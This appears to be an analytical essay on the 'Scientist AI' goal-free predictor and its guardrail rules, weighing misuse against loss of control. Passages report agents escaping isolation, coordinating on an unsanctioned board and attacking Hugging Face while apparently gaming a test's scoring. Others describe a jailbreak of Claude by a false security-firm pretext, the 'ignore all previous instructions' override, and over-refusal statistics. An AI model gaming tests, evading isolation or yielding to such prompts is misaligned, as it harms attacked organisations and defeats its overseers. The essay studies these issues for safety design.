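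The people an employer or government wants to find are usually a small minority. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 employees plan to sign a public letter criticizing management. A predictor flags 80 of them, but it also flags 5% of everyone else, or 495 people. Only 14% of the 575 people flagged plan to sign. If the predictor gives each of them a 14% probability, it is perfectly calibrated.

A manager who quietly refuses promotion to all 575 employees punishes 495 who planned nothing and 80 for something they had every right to do. Calibrated predictions let him estimate how often he will be wrong, but he may not care. A more accurate predictor would avoid flagging most of the 495 and find more of the critics, which would make it more useful for intimidation. Employees who knew about the predictor might also stop criticizing the management, whatever it predicted about them.

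Forecasts of crime raise a further problem because police records are incomplete. Suppose 10% of people in each of two districts commit a minor offense each year, and police record a fifth of the offenses in one district and two-fifths in the other. The records would show rates of 2% and 4%. A predictor trained on them could predict future records exactly and still make the second district look twice as criminal as the first. If the police moved patrols to the second district, they would record even more of its offenses.

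In principle, Scientist AI could estimate the chance that someone commits an offense separately from the chance that the police record one, because it treats a police record as a claim by a particular source. The operator would still have to ask about offenses rather than police records, and the Predictor would need some evidence about offenses the police miss.

Acting on forecasts makes them harder to check. If police detain everyone whose predicted risk of offending is above 70%, nobody can find out whether at least 70% of them would have offended if left free. A detained person can't prove the forecast wrong either, even if it was.

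### What the EU prohibits and what it leaves open

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited several of these uses since February 2025. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The table lists the bans most relevant to predicting and influencing people, along with some uses they don't cover.

| Prohibited use | Outside the ban |
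|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Accurate but one-sided messages, and influence without significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or a person's social or economic situation to the same effect | Other weaknesses, such as a recent bereavement |
| Scoring people on their behavior or personality, if this leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting | Proportionate scores used in the setting the data came from |
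| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Predictions that also rest on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and predictions about places |
| Deducing political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data such as faces | Deducing them from writing or purchases |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Inferring emotions elsewhere |

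The ban on manipulation covers effects as well as intentions, so an operator can't escape it by claiming that the software chose the message. But someone has to show that the message changed a decision and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. If letter A persuades 4% of the library's members, a member who rejoins can't tell whether the letter persuaded them. A campaign that slightly influenced a million people might change an election, but it would be hard to show that it was likely to cause any person or group significant harm.

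The Act classifies AI systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which means they are allowed but subject to specific duties. It exempts tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software for organizing a campaign. A predictor that ranked advertisements for campaign staff might qualify for this exemption, since voters would see the advertisements but not the rankings.

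The AI Act's ban on crime prediction wouldn't protect the employees who planned to sign the letter, because signing it is not a crime. EU data protection law might help them more, since it restricts the use of data revealing political opinions. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence agency could build a model to find likely dissidents without breaking Article 5.

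### Defensive and scientific uses

Models of people also have good uses, many of which rely on the same predictions. A health service could test 50 vaccination letters on simulated readers and send only the best few to a real trial. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that language models could help researchers run pilot studies, choose which interventions to try and spot published results that need repeating. Bickley reports that combining the model's forecasts with human ones gave better results than either alone. The simulations are also coming to need less computing power. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system small enough to run on a laptop that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics.

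A predictor could also protect the people receiving the messages. Participants in the 2026 persuasion study were poor at noticing false claims, so a reader might ask an honest predictor how likely each claim is to be true. The same system could check an AI agent's outgoing messages and block any that worked mainly by misleading the reader. Both uses would require the predictor to assess claims as fast as a chatbot produces them, which could take a lot of computation if it averages over many explanations for each answer.

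Researchers must decide how much of this work to share. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model trained on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies outside its training data, its predictions matched the range of human answers 26% better than the original model's. The data, model and code are public. The UK AI Security Institute does not share most of its transcripts from 2026, because they contain personal data and someone could use them, with the records of how much each conversation changed its reader's views, to train a more persuasive model.

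## Whether removing goals removes the danger or moves it to people

The tennis player's code and the library's mailing both relied on a predictor with no goals of its own, and people supplied the goals. Whether removing an AI's goals still makes it safer depends on how much of the danger comes from those goals and how much from the goals of its users.

### The case for removing goals and the case against

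Bengio, in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, reasons roughly as follows:

1. An AI system needs both the ability and the intention to do great harm on purpose. Wiping out humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long time, not one small mistake.
2. People probably won't stop AI systems from becoming more able.
3. Developers can build a system that understands the world very well and has no intentions.
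4. They should therefore remove the intention.

This works for harm that the system itself intends. The opposing argument starts from the total:

total risk = harm from the system's own goals + harm that people intend + accidents

Misuse also requires ability and intention, but the user supplies the intention, and a more accurate predictor increases the user's ability. On this view, the danger moves to whoever asks the questions or runs the scaffold.

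Bengio accepts much of this. He told CBS News that the risk of very dangerous use grows as systems become more intelligent. In the FAR.AI talk, he said that very intelligent machines could be dangerous instruments of power in the wrong hands even if nobody lost control of them.

The two arguments can both be right. Suppose a company could build an agent with a 6% chance of causing a disaster through its own goals and a 3% chance that somebody uses it to cause one. For an equally knowledgeable predictor, those chances might be 1% and 3%. The total falls from about 9% to about 4%, while misuse goes from a third of the danger to three-quarters of it. Misuse makes up a larger share only because the danger from the system's own goals shrank, since the chance of misuse is still 3%.

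But if misuse rose to 8%, the total would be back at 9%. That could happen if the predictor were more accurate than the agent it replaced, if it lacked the refusals that developers train into agents, or if people believed it was safe. For example, a government that would have kept a powerful agent secured might publish a predictor that its makers advertised as safe by design. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

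### Where the steps could fail

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that removing one ingredient of agency is enough to prevent most kinds of loss of control, but they did not claim that it ensures safety in general. Their argument also depends on the goals actually being absent. In their 2026 paper, they concede that a goal-directed process could in principle exist in the Predictor's weights without appearing in its verbal explanations. They reply that such a process would still need a long run of coordinated errors to do harm, but this again relies on a bound that nobody has tested.

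An appendix to the 2026 paper considers what happens as computing power grows without limit. The Predictor approaches the honest posterior, and the errors that a dangerous Predictor would have to make disappear. The argument must still assume that honest answers behind the guardrail add little enough harm, which Bengio and colleagues count as part of its "irreducible burden". On this analysis, even unlimited computing power would leave the danger of honest answers to the guardrail.

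A predictor lowers the risk from agents only if it replaces or restrains them. When someone in the audience at FAR.AI asked how to convince the top companies not to develop agents, Bengio answered, "We're not going to be able to do that." He expects the companies to go ahead because their survival is at stake. In the example above, the world would then have both the agent and the predictor, and the total risk would be about 13% instead of 9%, minus any reduction from using the predictor as a guardrail on the agent.

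Early evidence on such guardrails is mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested language-model agents that received predictions of what their actions would lead to. Giving those predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety. Using them to constrain the agents' actions sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and environments. The constraints could also reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, and they required substantially more computation. Nobody has yet trained a Predictor to LawZero's design, so these results are more relevant to LawZero's short-term plan to adapt existing language models as guardrails.

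Using a predictor as a guardrail also makes misuse harder to limit. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the system it guards. As companies build stronger agents, the predictor that restrains them has to become stronger too, and it could then give more help to a malicious person who got hold of it.

Better answers don't lead to more misuse if something else is holding the attacker back, which is a weakness in the shift argument. Active Site's trial found no clear benefit to novices in the laboratory, and predicting the effect of each reply made the leading chatbots only slightly more persuasive. How far the danger moves to people therefore depends on the threat.

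### Which threats need an agent

| Threat | What answers alone provide | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Ideas, the next thing to try, reasons for a failure | Use of software tools and automated laboratories |
| Cyberattacks | Likely weaknesses and the odds that a method works | Carrying out the attack, fast and against many targets |
| Persuasion and surveillance | The choice of message, and guesses about named people | Conversation with each person |
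| Loss of control | Influence through people who follow the advice | Almost everything else |

The argument that removing goals moves the danger to people is strongest for biological and chemical weapons. The user does the physical work, so a system that can't act still provides most of what the user needs. Bengio and colleagues themselves put the design of bioweapons first among the harms for which a user could exploit Scientist AI. An agent could help by operating an automated laboratory, but ordinary optimization software can already choose experiments for such a laboratory.

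Cyberattacks depend more on action. Breaking into a network takes many steps, and the attacker has to adapt to the result of each one. A list of likely weaknesses therefore helps a skilled attacker much more than anyone else, and removing agency would protect fairly well against unskilled users. It would protect less well against an operator with a scaffold, because every step of a cyberattack happens on computers and the scaffold can carry it out. Failed attempts are also often easy to repeat, and scaffolds help most with work of that kind.

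A predictor's answers are enough to choose a persuasive message, but most of the measured advantage of AI in persuasion came from conversation, which any chatbot can already provide. In an AFP interview reported by The Korea Times, Bengio worried about agents that form an individual connection with people and persuade them to act against the common interest. A predictor doesn't do that. Surveillance, by contrast, consists almost entirely of answers, and an employer or a government already has the means to act on them.

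Removing goals helps most with loss of control, since a system without goals has nothing to pursue against human wishes. Taking away a system's means of acting would not be enough because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, even a system that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read the answers. If it had hidden goals, it could use its answers to steer those people.

A system without goals may still have to choose between futures when its forecasts affect what happens. Suppose a village bakery has enough bread for an ordinary day. If the predictor publishes a 90% chance that the bread will run out by ten, people rush to the shop and the bread runs out nine times in ten. If it publishes 5%, people come at their usual times and the bread runs out one time in twenty. Either forecast would be accurate if published. In the 2026 design, the scaffold makes this choice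 using explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lower chance of harm. In this case, the design moves power over which future comes true from the Predictor to whoever writes the criteria.

### Attacks that people ordered and attacks that nobody ordered

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or produced login details that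 didn't work. These figures are Anthropic's own, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little evidence to check them.

People supplied the goals in that campaign, so a model with no goals of its own would not have hindered the attackers. A model that could not act would have hindered them somewhat, but they had already written software that connected Claude to hacking tools, so they knew how to build a scaffold. With only a predictor, they would have worked more slowly and lacked an agent trained for this kind of work. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio cites the attacks as a sign that language models' ability to help hackers has grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use.

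The best-known incident of 2026 had no human attacker. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which published its investigation in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The breaches happened during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured.

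Nobody at OpenAI had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. In September, Bengio hypothesized that incidents of this kind result from the way companies train their models. The models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, then rewards them for actions that bring results. The Scientist AI design leaves out both sources of goals, so if Bengio is right, it would prevent such incidents by removing their cause.

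At least part of the record can be read less dramatically. The companies were testing whether their agents could hack, so people had already given the agents something to attack, and better isolation would have kept them away from everyone else. But poor isolation doesn't explain why agents would coordinate on a message board that nobody had approved, and Bengio's account offers a reason.

The two kinds of incident can't be used to compare how common misuse and misalignment are, because both involved agents that left traces on other people's computers. Someone misusing a predictor could just read its answers, and there would be no victim to report it until much later. The public learned that Ekins and Urbina's software had generated 40,000 toxic molecules only because they published an account.

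### An assistant that refuses and a predictor that can't

Developers train commercial assistants such as Claude to be helpful and to refuse some requests. Because this training builds refusal into the model itself, it can stop a user even when no separate filter is running. The refusals can also fail. Anthropic reported that the GTG-1002 attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security company testing defenses. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safety training, can easily undo that training.

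The Predictor has no tendency to refuse requests or please users. LawZero claims that familiar jailbreaks "are likely to lose their grip" on the guardrailed system, but says the question needs more study. In its example, an assistant may obey an instruction to ignore all previous instructions, while the Predictor would treat it as a record that somebody wrote those words. Adding "I believe" to a false claim also shouldn't bias the Predictor's answer towards agreement.

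Nobody has tested this claim on a trained Predictor, because none exists. The argument for it rests on the design and covers only some attacks. Suppose a user asks how a certain make of safe opens and says that he owns one. An assistant might give in to a touching story about his late grandmother's jewelry. The Predictor should treat the story as evidence of ownership only to the extent that owners tell it more often than thieves do, which is an improvement.

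But suppose that of every 1,000 people who ask this question, 990 are owners and 10 are thieves. The correct estimate that any one of them is a thief is 1%. If the guardrail allowed any answer where that chance was below 2%, all ten thieves would get an answer without manipulating the Predictor, because they would look the same as the owners.

Attackers can also search for questions that the network gets wrong. Since 2013 researchers have fooled image classifiers with changes too small for a person to notice, even though classifiers don't follow instructions or try to please users. Bengio and colleagues expected a version of this problem in 2025. They compared the network's quick answers to human intuition, which advertisers and demagogues can manipulate, and proposed spending extra computation on suspicious queries to find explanations that correct its errors. Their 2026 paper claims only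 partial robustness. Its guarantee doesn't cover hostile queries, and it does not rule out attacks that corrupt the training data or the step that sorts facts from claims. LawZero's first guardrails may also be adapted language models, which could inherit the weaknesses of the assistants they come from.

The assistant may be slightly better protected than the Predictor against an operator or a thief with a copy of the weights. In his FAR.AI talk, Bengio said that anyone with an open model can delete the lines of code that contain its safety conditions, or train it further to remove its safety training. An operator can leave out the Predictor's guardrail because it is code around the weights, but removing an assistant's refusals takes at least further training because they are in the weights. An assistant might also refuse its own operator, such as an official who wants a list of dissidents,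 which the Predictor on its own would never do.

A model that can refuse its operator for good reasons could also refuse for bad ones, or seem to comply while working towards something else. Scientist AI gives up refusals to remove these risks, so it has to rely on institutions to restrain the operator.

### What to do about the people

Bengio has consistently said that the technical work needs governance alongside it. The 2025 proposal says that technical solutions alone cannot deal with misuse or conversion into an agent, and calls for laws, legal incentives and international treaties. In the FAR.AI talk, he said that even if researchers solved safety and control, a couple of countries and a few companies could use superintelligent AI to dominate everyone else economically, politically and militarily. He wants people to start thinking of advanced AI as a global public good. He told Transformer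 that the use of AI to preserve monopolies, or to strengthen politicians against their opponents, gets less attention than it deserves.

*AI Safety* (2026) takes a similar approach to engineering. It treats Scientist AI as one component that forecasts the consequences of an action, such as installing a software patch, and surrounds it with independent checks and operational controls. This is sensible, but the controls restrain an operator only if someone else can enforce them. If governance fails, Scientist AI would still reduce the risk from the system's own goals but would do little to stop a determined operator.

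Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put much less weight on the model as a defense against misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that the main defenses against misuse should be in the systems an attack has to pass through. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but email filters and web browsers can check the sender, the link and the thousands of identical copies. On this view, neither training a model to refuse nor removing its goals does much to prevent misuse, and restricting control of models to a few people or organizations creates other dangers.

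Their point about missing context applies to the Predictor too. The guardrail estimates the harm from releasing an answer using only information from the user and the scaffold, which is why the ten thieves got through. The downstream approach works best where defenders see many attempts and can learn from them, as with fraud and most hacking. It is less convincing for a biological weapon, where the first successful attempt might be a catastrophe. It also depends on AI spreading slowly enough for defenders to keep up, and the pace of agents in 2026 makes that harder to assume.

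Others would limit powerful AI whatever its form. Yudkowsky and Soares call in their book for an international halt to training more capable systems, mainly because they fear losing control of them. A 2023 US executive order was narrower, requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, it set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because of the knowledge they might contain, even though such models may only make predictions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

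A limit on capability would reduce both misuse and loss of control, and it would hold even if an operator built a scaffold or a thief took the weights. But the same predictions that help an attacker also help doctors and vaccine researchers, so a general limit on accurate prediction would seriously limit science. Bengio and colleagues suggest that systems limited to one field may be enough for now, since most research concerns one field at a time. Such systems would be less useful for a malicious plan that draws on several fields, though a system limited to virology could still be dangerous.

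CBS News reports that Bengio wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI systems. His own project aims to build a very capable one, which he justifies on the grounds that nobody is likely to stop. The strongest reason to build a powerful predictor soon is to have something trustworthy to restrain other people's agents, and that reason would be much weaker if a halt became realistic.

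## Refusing to answer when the estimated harm is too high

The Predictor never refuses a query, so refusals have to come from the guardrail. The scaffold queries the Predictor a second time, about the consequences of releasing its answer. If releasing it would raise the risk too much, the user gets the symbol "noprediction" instead of a probability.

LawZero gives the example of a user who submits the claim that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the claim a 55% chance of being true. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure will cause an event the designers have marked as harmful. LawZero calls that much too high, so the scaffold withholds the 55% figure.

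### How the rule measures a rise in risk

The guardrail also needs the probability of the same harm if the scaffold releases nothing, because the user may have other ways to make the toxin. LawZero's example doesn't give this baseline. Suppose it is 1%.

The rule in the 2026 paper compares the two probabilities as log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99 and log-odds of about −4.60. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7 and log-odds of about −0.85. For a designated harm H, the guardrail calculates:

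rise = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

In the toxin example, the rise is −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75. The scaffold withholds an answer when the rise reaches a threshold, α (alpha), that the designers choose. A threshold of 0.1 would let through answers that raise the odds of harm by up to about 10%. Releasing the toxin answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so any sensible threshold would block it. If releasing an answer would lower the risk, the rise counts as zero. Bengio and colleagues say that designers should choose α conservatively to allow for errors in the Predictor's estimates.

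The threshold α applies to each answer separately. Another limit, A_safe, caps the total rise in the log-odds of H from everything the system releases during its deployment, compared with a system that answers every question with "noprediction". The safety theorem uses A_safe to define a dangerous Predictor.

### What a relative measure rewards and ignores

Measuring increases in risk in log-odds suits harms that build up in steps. If a thief has one attempt at a safe with a three-digit combination, his chance of opening it is 0.1%. Learning one correct digit raises it to 1%, a second raises it to 10%, and the third makes success certain. A guardrail that blocked only rises of more than 10 percentage points would let the first two digits through. In log-odds, the first digit adds about 2.3 and the second about 2.4, so a threshold of 1 would block all three.

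The drawback is that log-odds ignore how large the risk is to begin with. The table compares the toxin example with two others.

| Case | Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Rise in log-odds | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin example | 1% | 30% | 3.75 | 29 |
| Very rare harm | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.69 | 0.0001 |
| Common harm | 20% | 33% | 0.69 | 13 |

The last two cases get the same score, although the second adds one chance in a million and the third adds more than one chance in eight. Any threshold strict enough to stop the third would also stop the second. Stopping the second might be right if H were a pandemic, but absurd if H were a broken window. Designers could set a separate threshold for each harm, since the theorem covers one harm at a time, or also limit the increase in percentage points.

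When malicious users are rare, the relative measure also barely depends on how rare they are. In the earlier example, 1 in 100 people who asked how a certain safe opens was a thief. Suppose that the answer raises a thief's chance of robbing one from 10% to 60%. Averaged over everyone who asks, the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, an increase of about 1.8 in log-odds. If only 1 in 10,000 were a thief, the risk would rise from 0.001% to 0.006%, which is also an increase of about 1.8.

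The guardrail in that example was based only on the chance that the user is a thief, so it would allow an answer in both cases. The 2026 rule would refuse in both, and in the second case it would turn away 9,999 honest owners to stop one thief. The rule is therefore stricter about rare misuse than it first appears.

### Choosing the harm

The result for the thieves depends heavily on how the designers word H. The figures above count only robberies by people who ask the question. Suppose H also covered robberies by everyone else, which add 5 percentage points to the risk whatever the system releases. In the case with 1 thief in 100, the risk would then go from about 5.1% to 5.6%, a relative rise of only about 0.1, even though the answer would help the thieves exactly as much as before.

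An even broader harm, such as "a burglary somewhere in the city this year", would make the guardrail useless because it is already practically certain. The 2026 paper keeps all probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the log-odds stay finite. The estimate for such a harm would already be at the upper limit, so no answer could raise it and every answer would pass.

Bengio and colleagues say that defining the harm H is a normative choice that people should make. Designers can write the definition in ordinary language, and the Predictor can weigh several interpretations. If they wrote "damage to a public building", the Predictor might be 40% sure that this included graffiti. An answer that made graffiti more likely would then raise the estimated probability of H, though by less than if the wording had clearly included graffiti. Ambiguous wording therefore makes the guardrail somewhat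 more likely to refuse than wording that clearly excludes the outcome.

They also concede that specifying harm well enough to withstand optimization would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human wishes. They reply that H doesn't have to be perfect here, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it. This is a fair answer for the Predictor, which doesn't optimize against H, but a malicious user may look for harms that the designers left out. The paper's examples of H include an AI escaping human oversight and a concentration of resources in a single actor. Some of the people choosing H might want that concentration themselves.

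### Many small answers

A rule that checks each answer separately does not limit their combined effect. Suppose the system refuses any answer that raises the log-odds of a harm by more than α = 0.1, and it releases 50 answers that each raise them by 0.09. If the increases add up, the total is 4.5, which raises the probability of a harm that started at 0.1% to about 8%.

The increase in risk from several answers together can be smaller or larger than the sum of the increases from each one. Fifty answers to nearly the same question might help an attacker no more than one, while two answers that are useless separately might be very useful together. The safety argument therefore treats staying under A_safe as a separate assumption.

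If the guardrail takes earlier queries into account, it can estimate a large rise in harm from releasing one half of the map to a user who already has the other. But harm can still build up gradually over many queries. The rule compares releasing the 50th answer with withholding it, after the first 49 have already gone out, so the baseline rises with each release. If two accounts each ask for half of the map, the guardrail can detect this only if the scaffold connects them, for example through query logs or identity checks.

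Bengio and colleagues suggest giving each deployment a risk budget. If A_safe is 0.5 and the increases in risk are additive, designers could cap each of 50 answers at 0.01. They could instead keep a running total. Five answers at 0.09 would then add up to 0.45, and the scaffold would have to refuse a sixth at 0.09.

Both methods have drawbacks. A cap of 0.01 would block answers that raise the odds of harm by as little as 1%, and no one knows whether a Predictor could estimate such small changes reliably. If all users share a running total, a few people asking risky questions could use up the budget for everyone else. Designers could reset the total regularly, an option that Bengio and colleagues leave to future work, but people would keep what they had learned. If a budget of 0.5 reset every month and the risks accumulated, the probability of a harm could rise from 0.1% to about 29% in a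 year.

### The cautious version from 2024

The guardrail's estimate of harm is an average over the explanations that fit the data, weighted by how plausible each one is. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had already looked for a more cautious approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, the average could badly underestimate the danger.

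Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The first predicts that an action will certainly be harmless, the second gives it a 1% chance of causing harm, and the third a 50% chance. The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 5%. The cautious method picks the theory with the largest product of its own probability and the chance of harm it predicts, then uses that theory's prediction as the estimate. Here that is the third theory, so the estimate is 50%.

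Bengio and colleagues proved in 2024 that, with enough data, this cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed source and that the true theory started with a nonzero probability. They also proved a version for data that change over time, which uses the highest estimate among all sufficiently plausible theories. A theory qualifies if its probability is at least a set share of the combined probability of itself and every more likely theory.

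That version is very sensitive to the cutoff. In the committee example, the third theory has 10% of the total, so a 5% cutoff includes it and gives an estimate of 50%, while a 20% cutoff excludes it and gives an estimate of 1%. The guarantee holds only if the cutoff is low enough, and how low depends on how plausible the true theory seemed at the start, which nobody knows.

The 2024 paper tested these guardrails in a simulated gambling game. At each turn, an agent pulled one of 10 levers, whose average payouts followed a hidden rule that the agent had to infer. The game lasted up to 25 turns but ended early if a payout went above a fixed limit, which made the machine explode. The researchers designed it so that profit and safety would conflict. They ran 10,000 games and compared the cautious guardrails with one that used the average and one that was given the true rule.

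With a very low cutoff, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every lever, so the agent rarely died but earned very little. With a high cutoff, it rejected few levers, and the agent died often. At cutoffs in between, it performed about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The method for independent data, which didn't suit this game, was about as strict as the lowest cutoffs.

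Even the cheating guardrail, which estimated every risk perfectly, let many agents die when it allowed any lever with up to a 10% chance of explosion. An agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 turns would die about 93% of the time. Many answers that each carry an acceptable risk can add up to a large risk in the same way, even if every estimate is perfect.

At high cutoffs in the experiment, the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theory guaranteed. But for levers with a true 50% chance of exploding, the estimate at these cutoffs was usually too low. The good overall record came from overestimating the risk of safer levers. A guardrail can therefore look reliable on average even if it fails on the most dangerous cases.

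The problems that Bengio and colleagues left open in 2024 included how to limit excessive caution, since there might always be a simple theory that fits the data and predicts harm from harmless actions. They also included the computation needed to search for the cautious theory before every decision. The 2026 rule uses the Predictor's averaged estimate and relies on a conservative α for the extra caution. Nobody appears to have published a later test of the cautious bound, and the 2026 paper contains no experiment on the new rule.

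### What the estimate leaves out

Even a perfectly calibrated guardrail can't distinguish a legitimate user from a malicious one if both submit the same query. Asking users why they want the information helps only if malicious users can't give a plausible reason.

The guardrail also has to forecast uses that may be years away. Suppose museum visitors ask the system which alloy an old safe is made of. The answer seems harmless, but two years later someone discovers that the alloy turns brittle in a common cleaning fluid. If nothing in the Predictor's training data pointed to this discovery, its low estimate was justified, but the scaffold can't take back the answers it has already released.

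This is a serious weakness for science at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues measure safety against the honest posterior, meaning what the available data support. They say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognize a hazard. A guardrail would probably work best on dangers that people already understand and less well on new ones, which an unusually good predictor might help people find first.

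### A limit that better estimates can't remove

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) formalizes the locksmith problem as a theorem. It considers questions for which every useful answer would help an attacker at least a little, and it assumes that the attacker can copy everything an honest user would type, including replies to follow-up questions. The safeguard then can't treat attackers and honest users differently, so any help it gives honest users also reaches attackers.

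Suppose a system can respond to a question about a jammed safe in three ways. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Response | Value to an owner | Value to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| General advice on maintenance | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Full diagnosis | 1 | 0.8 |

If the designers want owners to get an average value of at least 0.7, the best they can do is give general advice half the time and a full diagnosis the other half. Thieves who copy the owners then get an average of 0.45. No filter can lower that average while still giving owners 0.7, because the thieves always get the same mixture of answers as the owners. This minimum is the floor in the theorem, and it applies however intelligent the safeguard is, even to a perfect Predictor.

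The floor depends on which responses the system can give. The 2026 Scientist AI rule allows only the full probability or "noprediction". Without general advice in the table, owners could reach 0.7 only if the system gave the full diagnosis 70% of the time, and thieves would then get 0.56. A scaffold that could also release a rounded figure, or answer a more general version of the question, might do better. The Predictor's calibrated estimates could help designers find such partial answers and judge how much each would help an attacker.

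Useful answers, reliable safety and open access therefore can't all hold at once. Designers can keep any two of them. They can refuse everything, accept a certain amount of help to attackers, or require something that attackers can't copy and that predicts how people will really use the answer. The paper calls this a trusted credential. It also gives a minimum standard for one:

help allowed to attackers + separation + copying error ≥ floor

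Separation measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently the credential is distributed among honest and malicious users. Copying error measures how imperfectly the attacker imitates an honest user in other respects. If the floor is 0.45, the designers will accept 0.1 and copying is perfect, the separation must be at least 0.35. It would then have to be possible to use the credential to tell honest users from malicious ones correctly at least 67.5% of the time when both kinds are equally common. Even that might not be enough. To give attackers no help at all, the system could answer only people whose credentials no attacker can get.

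Splitting a project into many questions doesn't help the defender either. The theorem shows that the floors for separate sessions add up, even when a safeguard has a record of all of them. For an attacker who needs only one success, a 5% chance on each new attempt becomes about a 92% chance over 50 attempts.

This is a worst-case result. Its scores measure how useful an answer would be to an attacker, not how likely he is to use it or how much damage he would do. It also depends on how well attackers can copy honest users. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* cites a test in which attackers who could study each defense in advance succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 recent defenses. It also points to the false identity that the GTG-1002 hackers used with Claude. A beginner might copy an expert's questions badly, which would lower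 the floor. The theorem therefore gives designers most reason to worry about skilled attackers, who also seem likely to gain most from a scientific predictor.

### False refusals and their cost to science

The guardrail can't separate honest and malicious users who look the same, so designers have to choose between answering more attackers and refusing more researchers. The copyable-context paper cites two benchmarks on which existing language models refused many harmless requests that merely resembled dangerous ones. It also cites a study in which models were more likely to refuse authorized work on defending computer systems, and another in which honest users could get the help they needed only by explaining themselves further.

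A guardrail that reasons about consequences should avoid some of these errors. A keyword filter might refuse a question about killing weeds because it contains the word "kill", whereas a good Predictor would estimate almost no rise in risk. Other questions would still be difficult, such as why a virus spreads easily, because the same information is useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers.

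Refusals would also affect some fields more than others. An astronomer might never see one, while a virologist might find that the system refuses most of the questions where it would help her most. The crystal grower in the earlier example avoided more than half of her trials because a predictor ranked her recipes. If the guardrail withheld the probabilities of the three best recipes, she might assume they were no better than the rest and lose most of the benefit.

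A user might also learn something from the refusal itself. If a man planning a surprise party for Saturday says "no" when his wife asks about any other day but refuses to answer about Saturday, she can work out the date. The toxin rule has a similar weakness. If the Predictor had given the claim almost no chance of being true, releasing that figure would have done little harm, so a refusal suggests that the claim is plausible. The rule measures harm relative to withholding the answer, so it doesn't count what the refusal reveals. Designers could avoid this leak by refusing whole topics whatever the answer, but the system would then refuse even more honest questions.

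Withholding an answer can also do harm. Suppose a vet asks whether a plant that a dog has eaten is poisonous, and the guardrail refuses because a poisoner could use the answer. If H covers only deliberate poisonings, the dog's death wouldn't count against the refusal. Bengio and colleagues say that their rule assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that situations where withholding is risky need a separate analysis. A system for doctors during an epidemic would need that analysis.

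The same problem arises when the guardrail checks another AI's actions, which The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes as LawZero's immediate goal. If the guardrail stopped an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, the result could be worse than if the agent had finished. Bengio and colleagues say these uses need a safe default action but don't specify one.

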